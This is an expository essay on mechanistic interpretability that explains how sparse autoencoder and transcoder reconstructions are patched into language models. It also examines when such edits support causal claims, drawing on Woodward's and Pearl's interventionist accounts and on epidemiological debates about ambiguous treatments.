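# When patching learned reconstructions into a neural network supports causal claims

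## Reconstructions and how they are patched into a network

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Much of this work concerns language models, which take in text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Anyone with access to such a network can read all the numbers inside it, but there are a great many, and most have no obvious meaning. One popular approach is to train a second model to rewrite the network's internal numbers as a short list of active units, which people can try to label. Researchers then change a unit, put the rewritten numbers back into the network, and see what happens to the output.

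If the output changes, the researcher can sometimes correctly conclude that the network itself relies on whatever the unit stands for. Whether this conclusion holds depends on the exact edit and the exact claim. The second model only approximates the numbers it rewrites, so the edit may change more than the researcher intended, and it may put the network in a state that no ordinary text would produce. Philosophers and statisticians who study causation address this kind of problem with the theory of interventions.

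### Activations and activation patching

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, computes a vector at every layer for every token position. Any such vector is an activation. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is cheap to study, the main vector at each position has 768 entries. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. With most of the indices left out, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write a layer as two additions:

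$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_h \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Every sublayer adds its output to a running total at each position, called the residual stream. All later sublayers take their input from this total, so an edit to the stream at one layer can affect everything after it.

Activation patching means running the network, overwriting an activation partway through, and letting the rest of the network compute as usual. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. A clean run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" stores the activations. A corrupted run on "The Colosseum is in" gives the output to compare against. A patched run repeats the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one component's activation with its stored value from the clean run. If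 the network now answers "Paris", that component matters for the answer.

A patch that changes the output shows that the activation matters for the *difference* between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt would pick out where the network stores the language of the text, and could miss the components that recall landmarks. The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Copying a working activation into a broken run tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether the behaviour needs it. Suppose the answer depends on a component C that fires only when A and B are both right. Restoring A alone does nothing, because B is still wrong, but breaking A alone ruins the answer. If either A or B is enough for C, restoring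 A alone fixes the answer and breaking A alone has no effect.

Ablation is a related but cruder method, in which the researcher overwrites an activation with zeros or with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda find the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation, but they generally prefer values from a second prompt. The network itself produces those values when run on real text, whereas a reconstruction comes from a different model.

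### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers accept a reconstruction anyway because the network's own neurons are hard to interpret, since each tends to respond to many unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that networks represent properties as directions in activation space, and fit in more directions than the space has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to recover those directions from the activations alone.

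It has two parts. An encoder $E$ turns an activation $x$ into a much longer vector $z$, nearly all of whose entries are zero, and a decoder $D$ turns $z$ back into something close to $x$. The entries of $z$ are the latents. In the standard version, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set it out,

$$z = E(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad D(z) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

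where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Each latent $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$, its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The reconstruction $D(z)$ is just the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\|x - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The squared error favours accurate reconstructions, the penalty favours few, small active latents, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Gao and colleagues replace the penalty with a constraint that keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the others to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token.

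The reconstruction error, $e = x - D(z)$, is the part of $x$ that the latents leave out. Adding $e$ to $D(z)$ therefore recovers $x$ exactly, but nothing in the training guarantees that $e$ is harmless noise. In the SAEs that Marks, Rager and colleagues trained on a small model in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), $e$ made up 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations. Part of $e$ comes from shrinkage, in which the penalty on $\sum_i |z_i|$ pulls active latents below their best-fitting values. The missing amount ends up in $e$, along the directions that the latents are supposed to account for.

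A transcoder looks almost the same on paper but has a different job. It takes the *input* of a component, usually an MLP, and predicts that component's *output*. Dunefsky and colleagues train theirs to minimise

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the decoded prediction, so the error here is the real MLP output minus the predicted one. An SAE redescribes a state the network is in, whereas a transcoder offers a substitute for a step of the computation. The attraction is that the substitute has simple wiring. The direct contribution of latent $i$ in one transcoder to latent $j$ in a later one is $z_i\,(d_i \cdot w_j)$, with $w_j$ the direction the later encoder responds to. The product in brackets depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input. Through a real MLP the corresponding quantity changes from prompt to prompt. The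 price is that a transcoder needs a particular component to imitate, while researchers can train an SAE directly on the residual stream, which *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) counts as the only advantage SAEs have left. Accuracy is less settled. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least on a par with SAEs, but in *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public release of SAEs, transcoders raised the network's loss more than SAEs on MLP outputs did at the same sparsity. Exchanging MLPs for transcoders wholesale gives what researchers call a replacement model.

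Many papers call the units of an SAE or transcoder "features", which confuses a unit in the second model with a property that the original network represents and uses. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that, across 13 public transcoders, only the latents that closely matched a single neuron had a stable counterpart in the underlying MLP. The others varied more from one training run to the next and did not match the way the MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. A latent with a clear label can therefore still be partly the result of chance in training.

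### The edits

Researchers can put a decoder's output back into the network in several ways. These are easy to confuse because papers tend to describe all of them as intervening on a feature.

Full substitution replaces $x$ with $D(z)$ without changing the latents, so it removes only $e$. Researchers mostly use it to test the SAE.

To change a latent *inside* the reconstruction, one encodes $x$, changes $z$ to some $z'$, and passes $D(z')$ on. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) use this approach in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* and note that the resulting vector reflects both the intended change and the method's error.

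The error-kept edit adds $e$ back. Because the decoder is linear, everything except the altered latent cancels:

$$D(z') + e = D(z') + x - D(z) = x + (z'_i - z_i)\,d_i$$

This edit keeps the original activation and moves it along one direction. Zeroing a latent this way subtracts $z_i d_i$. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) removes whole sets of latents this way at every token position. The transcoder version is nearly identical. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the real MLP runs as normal and the edit adds $W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$ to its output.

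The new value $z'_i$ can come from a second input. Marks and colleagues take pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and ask how much the preference for "are" over "is" changes when a latent takes its value from the other prompt. They estimate most of these effects from gradients because swapping latents one by one would be too slow. They also treat the error as a component that can be swapped. Swapping all the latents and the error gives exactly the second prompt's activation, so the edit is then equivalent to ordinary activation patching.

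The other option is to pick the number by hand. Clamping sets a latent to a multiple $\alpha$ of $m_i$, the largest value it reaches on some reference text. Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to 10 times its maximum, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. With a latent for errors in code clamped to 3 times its maximum, the model made up an error message for correct code. At −5 times, it predicted the output that buggy code would have given without the bug. A ReLU encoder never outputs a negative number, so no text could give the latent this negative value. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, defines clamping with the reconstruction error kept and found that it steered worse on average than adding $\alpha m_i d_i$ to $x$. The two methods are equivalent when the latent starts at zero. Otherwise, clamping moves the activation by a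 different amount at each token, depending on the latent's starting value.

A made-up example with three dimensions and two latents shows how much these edits can differ. Let $x = (4, 3, 1)$, with directions $d_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0, 1, 0)$ and no constant term. Suppose the encoder returns $z = (3.5, 3)$, where the 3.5 is a little low because of shrinkage. Then the reconstruction is $D(z) = (3.5, 3, 0)$ and the error is $e = (0.5, 0, 1)$.

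| Edit | What replaces $x$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full substitution | $D(z)$ | (3.5, 3, 0) |
| Zero latent 1 inside the reconstruction | $D(z')$, with $z'_1 = 0$ | (0, 3, 0) |
| Zero latent 1, error kept | $x - z_1 d_1$ | (0.5, 3, 1) |
| Swap latent 1 with an input where its value is 1 | $x + (1 - z_1)\,d_1$ | (1.5, 3, 1) |
| Clamp latent 1 to 10 times its maximum of 5 | $x + (50 - z_1)\,d_1$ | (50.5, 3, 1) |

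Zeroing latent 1 inside the reconstruction also removes the third coordinate, which is unrelated to latent 1. That edit should therefore be compared with the run that uses $D(z)$, because comparing it with the untouched network counts the missing reconstruction error as part of the latent's effect. Keeping the error avoids this but leaves 0.5 in the first coordinate, so something can remain along latent 1's direction even when the latent is zero. The clamped vector is about ten times as long as the original.

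### Measuring the change in output

The network's last step produces one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities. Papers in this literature repeatedly use three measures of how those outputs change.

The logit difference is the logit of one answer minus that of another, which equals the difference between their log probabilities. Cross-entropy loss is minus the log of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a body of text; with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole unedited distribution $P$ with the edited one $Q$:

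$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The KL divergence between the original and patched networks' output distributions is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and unlike cross-entropy, it doesn't require a correct answer. Average cross-entropy can stay the same when an edit helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

These measures can disagree badly. Pretend the vocabulary has three tokens, and that the right continuation is "Rome":

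| | Rome | Paris | other | Logit difference, Rome − Paris | Cross-entropy | KL from unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.08 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Edit A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Edit B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.45 |

Edit A removes the preference for Rome over Paris. Edit B keeps that preference but shifts probability to something irrelevant. Logit difference does not change under edit B, cross-entropy is the same for both edits, and KL is larger for B. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures and trust logit difference most when they conflict. But they warn that a patch that damages the network indiscriminately can look like a specific effect in logit difference, because it flattens the output and so lowers whichever answer was on top. They therefore also look at the individual answers. Raw probabilities are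 worse for comparing effects, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Papers on SAEs often report a score called loss recovered. To compute it, the researcher measures cross-entropy three times: with the network unchanged, with full substitution, and with the activation set to zero.

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{recon}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

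A perfect reconstruction scores 100% and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both use this definition.

Ablating the residual stream halfway through a network nearly destroys the network's performance, which makes the score's denominator so large that almost any reconstruction scores well. Suppose the loss is 2 nats for the untouched network, 3 with the reconstruction, and 13 with the ablation. The score is $(13 - 3)/(13 - 2)$, or about 91%. Yet a rise from 2 to 3 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token fell from 13.5% to 5%, which is a severe loss of ability for a language model. If the baseline were a gentler ablation with a loss of 6, the same reconstruction would score 75%.

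When Gao and colleagues put the reconstructions of their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the zero-ablation score was 98.2%, but the resulting loss was that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They think the compute comparison is the more natural measure. Others report the raw increase in loss, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does for nine models. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite, treats a good trade-off between sparsity and accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE. That seems right, because a low loss shows that the reconstruction kept most of what the network needs for prediction, but not that any single latent corresponds to something the network uses.

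### When zeroing a latent changes the answer

Suppose the examples that most strongly activate a latent all mention Rome. A researcher sets the latent to zero on the prompt "The Colosseum is in", and the network's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". This change has several possible explanations. The network may represent a Rome property along the latent's direction and use it to answer. If the researcher patched in the edited reconstruction without adding back the reconstruction error, the missing error may have caused the change. The latent's direction may also overlap with one that carries other information, such as that the answer should be an Italian city, so that zeroing the latent removed some of that information too. Or the edited activation could be unlike any the network produces on text, and later layers may have responded to it through a mechanism that plays no part in ordinary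 answers.

If full substitution alone still gives "Rome", and the error-kept edit still gives "Paris", the missing error did not cause the change to "Paris". The overlap and the strange activation are harder to rule out, because adding the error back removes neither.

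## What makes an edit an intervention, and on which variable

After zeroing the Rome latent, the researcher knows which vector went into the network and which answer came out, but not yet whether writing that vector counts as removing Rome. Theories of causation based on interventions treat every intervention as a change to a named variable, so the researcher has to say which variable the edit changed before drawing a causal conclusion.

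### The do-operator

The computer scientist Judea Pearl describes a causal system with one equation per variable:

$$X_i = F_i(Pa_i, U_i)$$

$Pa_i$ stands for the direct causes of $X_i$ that appear in the model, and $U_i$ for the influence of everything left out. To set $X_i$ to a value $x$, one replaces the equation for $X_i$ with $X_i = x$ and leaves all the other equations unchanged. Pearl writes this as $do(X_i = x)$.

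Setting a variable is different from observing it. In *Causation and Manipulability*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, James Woodward gives the example of a barometer. Its reading predicts storms because air pressure affects both, but moving the needle by hand doesn't cause a storm.

A neural network is already a list of such equations, and for a given prompt they need no $U_i$ term. Overwriting the activation at layer 10 deletes the equation that computed it from layer 9, while later layers run as before on the new value. Suppose a tiny network has an input $u$ of 0 or 1, two internal values $a = u$ and $b = u$, and an output $y = b$. Across inputs, $a$ predicts $y$ perfectly, but on the input $u = 0$, $do(a = 1)$ leaves both $b$ and $y$ at 0. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this kind of predictive success to recovering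 a word from the ripples made by throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might do this, but that doesn't mean the pond represents the word.

### Woodward's four conditions

Pearl's definition requires an intervention to leave all other mechanisms intact, apparently including the one that links $X$ to its effects. Woodward finds this awkward if we intervene to find out whether $X$ affects $Y$ at all. He doesn't mention that link in his own conditions for an intervention $I$ on $X$ with respect to $Y$. In the table, $X$ is the activation at the last token position of one layer, and $Y$ is the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris".

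| Condition | In a network |
|---|---|
| M1: $I$ is the only cause of $X$ | Overwriting the activation cuts it off from earlier layers. Adding a steering vector does not, since the sum still depends on the prompt. |
| M2: $I$ does not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$ | This fails if the code edits every token position, because later attention heads also read the other positions. |
| M3: nothing that causes $I$ also affects $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$ | This fails if the researcher edits only prompts about Italy and compares them with unedited prompts about France. The topic then determines both who gets the edit and what the answer is. |
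| M4: other causes of $Y$ keep their values, unless they lie on the path from $I$ through $X$ to $Y$ | Activations at other positions in the same layer must stay as they were, and so must the random seed if the network samples its text. |

In medicine, a placebo effect violates M2, because giving patients a pill may help them even if the drug in it does nothing. M3 is easier to meet in a network than in medicine, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the edit. Doctors have to randomise who gets a drug, since the same patient cannot both take it and not take it.

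Failing M1 is often acceptable. In statistics, a soft intervention is a change that adds to a variable's usual causes without cutting them off. An example is an experiment that gives people random income on top of what they earn. Adding the same steering vector on every prompt is a close analogue. Clamping is a looser one, because the amount it adds varies with the prompt. Dong argues in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that soft interventions can be good ways to measure an effect, and are sometimes the only ones available.

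Woodward defines the effect itself as a difference between two settings of $X$ against the same background $B$:

$$Y_{do(x),\,B} - Y_{do(x'),\,B}$$

In a network, $B$ includes the prompt and all the activations that the edit does not touch. The edit's effect can depend on $B$ because networks are nonlinear. If $y = \text{ReLU}(x + u - 1)$, raising $x$ from 0 to 1 leaves $y$ at 0 when $u = 0$ but raises $y$ by 1 when $u = 1$. An effect measured on the Colosseum prompt may therefore be absent on the next prompt, even though both measurements are correct.

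### Naming the variable

Overwriting a whole activation vector while holding everything else fixed meets all four conditions, whatever value the researcher writes. In the made-up example with two latents, clamping replaced the network's own activation, (4, 3, 1), with (50.5, 3, 1). The new vector is very strange, but $do(x = (50.5, 3, 1))$ is still an exact intervention on $x$. It supports the claim that the network would produce a particular output if the layer held this vector, and running the network shows whether that is true.

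As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out, a network's low-level causal facts are in a sense no mystery, since anyone with the weights can compute them. Researchers want something shorter and more general, so they describe an edit such as "$do(x = (0.5, 3, 1))$" as "we removed Rome".

This new description needs further premises. It may be ambiguous, because several vectors may count as lacking Rome but lead to different answers. Or the edit may be fat-handed, meaning it also changed something else that affects the answer. Neither possibility casts doubt on the intervention on $x$.

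Dong notes that the conditions for an ideal intervention assume that any related variables are related causally. But if the network does represent Rome, the representation is presumably *part* of the activation, not a later effect of it. The edit then seems to violate M2, because it reaches the output through $x$, which is a different variable from Rome. Dong follows Woodward in revising the condition so that a route through whatever makes up the variable does not count as a violation. That seems right, but the researcher then has to say which part of $x$ makes up Rome. The rest of $x$ still counts as other causes of the answer, which the edit must leave unchanged.

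### Four claims that one edit might support

Suppose that the error-kept edit on the Rome latent changes the answer to "Paris". A paper could report this as any of four claims:

| Claim | For the Rome latent |
|---|---|
| Edit claim | Writing this vector on this prompt changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". |
| Control claim | Moving activations along this direction reliably changes whether the network answers "Rome". |
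| Feature claim | The network represents Rome, and this representation affects its answer. |
| Natural-mechanism claim | On ordinary prompts about the Colosseum, the unedited network answers "Rome" by using this representation. |

An edit claim needs only a matched comparison, in which nothing differs between the two runs except the edit and its consequences.

A control claim also requires the effect to recur across a range of edit strengths and on prompts that weren't used to choose the direction. The claim should specify which prompts and strengths it covers. It doesn't have to address what the direction represents in the network or whether the network ever uses it. A control claim may be enough for someone who only wants a model to stop doing something.

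The feature claim needs evidence that the edit changed the feature in question and no other relevant cause. Successfully steering the model doesn't provide this evidence. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines attention heads that earlier work had identified as where a model stores the concept of truthfulness. With a heuristic edit, those heads looked quite different from random ones. But when the researchers searched for the best edit at each set of heads, editing 16 randomly chosen heads often steered the model just as well. The edit's success was therefore not evidence that the selected heads stored the concept. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) had already warned that changing behaviour by editing a component doesn't show that the component is necessary for the behaviour, or even the best place to edit.

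The same evidence can also support more than one label for a direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a direction that seems to represent honesty, found by contrasting two sets of texts. If the honest texts were also more formal, the contrast also supports calling it a formality direction. Testing on texts that are honest but informal, or formal but dishonest, can help show which label fits. In the Rome case, the equivalent test would use prompts whose answer is another Italian city, to see whether the edit damages those as well.

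A feature claim can be true while the natural-mechanism claim is false. Suppose a network has a Rome feature that pushes the answer towards "Rome" whenever it is active, but the feature stays at zero on prompts about landmarks because a different component retrieves the city. Turning the feature up would produce "Rome", even though the feature plays no part in the network's ordinary answer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a less obvious way this can happen: an edit can activate parts of the network that are inactive on natural activations, and these parts can produce exactly the output the researcher predicted. A natural-mechanism claim therefore needs evidence about the route from the edit to the output, and evidence that the feature affects the output on ordinary inputs.

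Zeroing a latent that is active on an ordinary prompt is better evidence for this than turning up one that isn't. But if zeroing has no effect, that is only weak evidence against it. For example, if $Z = X$ and $Y = 2X - 2Z$, changing $X$ alone never changes $Y$, because the two routes cancel. $X$ still has a direct effect of 2 on $Y$, which appears when $Z$ is held fixed. A backup that takes over when the main component fails can hide an effect in the same way. Woodward describes a geneticist who suspects that one group of genes backs up another, and so fixes the backup as inactive before varying the main group. The equivalent in a network is to hold later components at their original values while patching an earlier one.

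Millière and Buckner add that, on mainstream philosophical theories, an activation represents something only if it carries information about that thing, influences behaviour in a task-relevant way, and can *misrepresent* it. Intervention studies seldom test the last requirement. It suggests a check that needs no edit. If the network uses the latent to place landmarks, the latent should tend to be wrong on the prompts where the network puts a landmark in the wrong city.

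### Must the intervention be possible?

Philosophers disagree about whether "$X$ causes $Y$" requires that an intervention on $X$ be possible. On the *setting* view, one only imagines replacing the equation for $X$, whether or not anything could replace it. On the *possibility-constrained* view, the claim is true only if $Y$ would change under an intervention on $X$ that is possible in some sense.

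Woodward favours requiring that interventions be possible, but he interprets "possible" generously. The moon's gravity causes the tides, yet there may be no physical process that could move the moon without also disturbing the tides in some other way. He still counts the intervention as possible because we can use Newtonian theory to determine what would happen to the tides. His test is whether we can describe the change coherently and use well-founded theory to determine its result.

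Woodward keeps a constraint mainly because the setting view would count almost any lawful dependence of one quantity on another as causal. In general relativity, the field equations link matter and energy to the geometry of spacetime. But one cannot specify the matter and energy without referring to the geometry, so it is doubtful that one could intervene on them "surgically". The measured spins of two entangled particles are also linked by law, but most physicists deny that either causes the other. A third example is a variable for an animal's kind, with the values lizard, kitten and raven. One can write an equation that gives warm blood for kittens and cold blood for lizards, and then switch the value. But we have no idea what it would be to change the same animal from a lizard into a kitten, and Woodward doubts that this equation describes a cause.

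Alexander Reutlinger and Luke Glynn propose dropping the constraint and instead setting $X$ by a small "miracle", a local breach of the laws of nature, and seeing what follows. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, Woodward replies that this gives different verdicts on the cases above, and that it is unclear where to put the miracle without already knowing something about the causes. The first point will not persuade those who think that being a raven causes blackness.

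For edits to a whole activation, the dispute hardly matters. A few lines of code can write any vector, and the remaining layers determine the output, so the intervention passes Woodward's test more easily than moving the moon does. The constraint matters more when the claim names a feature. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent for code errors to −5 times its maximum, they wrote a definite vector, but it is less clear what it would mean for the network to represent a negative amount of code error. The direction may have a natural opposite, such as correct code, but this needs separate evidence.

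A "possible" activation could also mean a reachable one, which some prompt produces exactly. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) show that steering nearly always produces unreachable activations. Only finitely many prompts fit into a model's context window, so they produce only finitely many activations at a layer, within a continuous space. Mishra and colleagues prove that, with probability one over the random starting weights, a steered activation matches none of these, and they argue that training preserves this property. The result covers random steering vectors and those computed as the difference between two sets of prompts. Even if a vector is chosen to produce a reachable activation at one token position, it almost surely produces an unreachable one at the next. They also tried to recover prompts from steered activations in three open-weight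 models and found no match.

Their purpose was to warn that steering a model into bad behaviour doesn't show that a prompt could do the same. As a standard for interpretability, though, exact reachability is too strict, because it would rule out moving an activation by a millionth of a unit, which in most cases surely makes no difference. It is also too lax, because the theorem counts every string of tokens as a prompt, including gibberish that no user would type.

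For a natural-mechanism claim, the edited activation should be close enough to the natural distribution that later layers process it as they normally would. Grant and colleagues argue that the harm from leaving that distribution depends on the claim being made. Edit and control claims can still hold outside it, as long as they are limited to the edits tested.

### Calls to state the assumptions

Two position papers from 2026 argue that interpretability researchers routinely treat evidence for a weaker claim as if it supported a stronger one. Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions, which has three rungs: what correlates with what, what happens under an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support claims on a higher one. For instance, if overwriting an activation makes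 a model refuse a request, that shows the edit changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the edit will work against new jailbreaks.

In a pilot study of 50 papers and 186 claims, Joshi and colleagues compared each claim's wording with the method behind it. For 53.5% of the claims, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports, typically through terms such as "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit". Excluding mismatches due only to conventional phrasing lowered the share to 47%. Language models did most of the annotation, and hedged claims counted at full strength, so "may encode" scored the same as "encodes". As the researchers stress, the study therefore measures how readers could interpret the wording, not how often the findings are wrong.

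They also describe claims about what would have happened in a particular case as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for activations, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with a different activation and see whether the model refuses. The hard part is again finding out whether the new activation differs only in the named feature.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) object that papers leave out their identification assumptions and instead offer validation scores, such as the size of an ablation effect, as if these established the cause. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the data to settle the causal claim. One assumption for activation patching is that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. One for SAEs is that the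 latents match the network's own units of representation and are not just one of many equally good ways to divide up the activations.

The first audit covers ten deliberately chosen papers, rated by a single coder. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None included a test that could have falsified an assumption. Five papers, including those by Templeton and colleagues and Dunefsky and colleagues, treated a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two, and three more did so partially.

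A larger audit of 30 papers, by two human coders, also found no dedicated section. It found the substitution of validation scores in 19 to 26 papers, depending on how disagreements were resolved. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, so they could hardly have found a section in the main text. The zero out of 30 therefore adds very little to the zero out of ten. The coders also agreed poorly about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The audits make it plausible that disclosure is rare, but they are too weak to establish how rare.

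Lin and Liu want papers to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. Authors should test each core assumption, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it. They should then discuss what happens to the conclusions if the assumption fails.

One objection is that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need any of this. Lin and Liu answer that papers with engineering aims can avoid causal language. Nanda and others had made a more developed case in 2025 for judging interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues respond that success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if the method has found something that still matters outside the proxy, so generalising still requires assumptions. For a control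 claim, however, extensive testing under realistic conditions may provide most of the evidence needed, and Joshi and colleagues accept that such testing partly addresses worries about reliability.

For the Rome latent, such a disclosure would state that the paper makes a feature claim based on an error-kept edit. It would list the assumptions that the edited vector no longer represents Rome and that the edit did not change other causes of the answer. It would also describe a result that would count against the claim, such as the network still answering "Rome" when given a second vector that there is equally good reason to think does not represent Rome.

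## Ambiguous interventions: one feature value, many activations

If two vectors both count as lacking Rome but lead to different answers, "removing Rome" has no single effect, and an experiment that tries only one of the vectors won't reveal this. Philosophers and epidemiologists have debated the same problem in medicine, mostly in discussing cholesterol and obesity.

### Two ways to have medium cholesterol

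In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who conclude from an observational study that high total cholesterol causes heart disease. Unknown to them, total cholesterol is made up of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In this example, each is either high or low, and the total is medium when exactly one is high.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Probability of heart disease |
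|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 |

Nobody can change total cholesterol except by changing HDL or LDL. Setting it to medium therefore makes the probability of heart disease either 0.1 or 0.8, depending on whether HDL or LDL ends up high. The rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so the same intervention can protect people or harm them. Among people whose total cholesterol is already medium, the rate is 0.61, which differs from both intervention results.

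A randomised trial doesn't resolve the ambiguity. If the trial uses a drug that raises HDL and lowers LDL, the treated group will have a heart disease rate of about 0.1, and a larger trial of the same drug will estimate the same rate with narrower error bars. The data won't show that another drug could reach the same total cholesterol and produce a rate of 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines would accept both rates as an answer, or "can't tell", or possibly an average weighted by how likely each combination of HDL and LDL is. They call a single number misleading if it comes without a warning that it is one of several.

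In their second example, the probability of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 for low, medium or high total cholesterol, regardless of which part is high. Both ways of reaching medium now give 0.3, so the effect is determinate, and a researcher who doesn't know about HDL can safely talk about total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. But HDL also causes another disease, whose probability is 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. Setting the total to medium still has no determinate effect on that disease, so the same cause can be specified well enough for one outcome but not for another.

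### Does obesity shorten life?

Epidemiologists discuss this under the name of consistency. If a person received treatment $a$, consistency says that the outcome we observed is the outcome this person would have had under treatment $a$:

$$Y^{a} = Y \quad \text{whenever } A = a$$

This assumes that each person has only one outcome under "treatment $a$". The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) gives the example of a man called Zeus who gains 20 kg between the ages of 35 and 40. In one universe he gains the weight by exercising less and dies of a heart attack at 49. In another he gains it by eating more and has no fatal heart attack before 50. So Zeus has no single outcome under a weight gain of 20 kg.

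Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, made this criticism of many observational studies of obesity and mortality. The studies don't specify which interventions on body mass index (BMI) they compare, and different ways of bringing the same person to the same BMI could lead to different mortality. Hernán and Taubman recommend studying things like diet and exercise if the aim is to inform policy.

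A treatment has to be specified precisely enough that experts agree the remaining variation makes no difference. For example, nobody needs to specify whether people should run clockwise or anticlockwise around the park. According to *Causal Inference*, we can never have more than this kind of agreement, and later research could overturn it. Vagueness in a treatment can also be hard to notice. Two randomised trials of an operation could follow identical protocols in identical populations and get very different death rates, because one trial assigned its riskiest patients to experienced surgeons and the other assigned surgeons without regard to risk.

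VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give each version its own label. $Y_j(a, k)$ is the outcome for person $j$ under treatment $a$ delivered by means $k$, for example surgery by surgeon $k$. Versions can be ignored if

$$Y_j(a, k) = Y_j(a, k') \quad \text{for every person } j \text{ and every pair of versions } k, k'$$

If this condition fails, an average may still be useful. A patient who cannot choose the surgeon wants to know the average outcome of surgery across the available surgeons. That average is reliable for future patients only if they get the same mix of surgeons. In the cholesterol example, 27% of people with medium total cholesterol have high HDL and 73% have high LDL. An intervention that produced the two combinations in those proportions would give a rate of 0.61, but a drug that always raises HDL would not.

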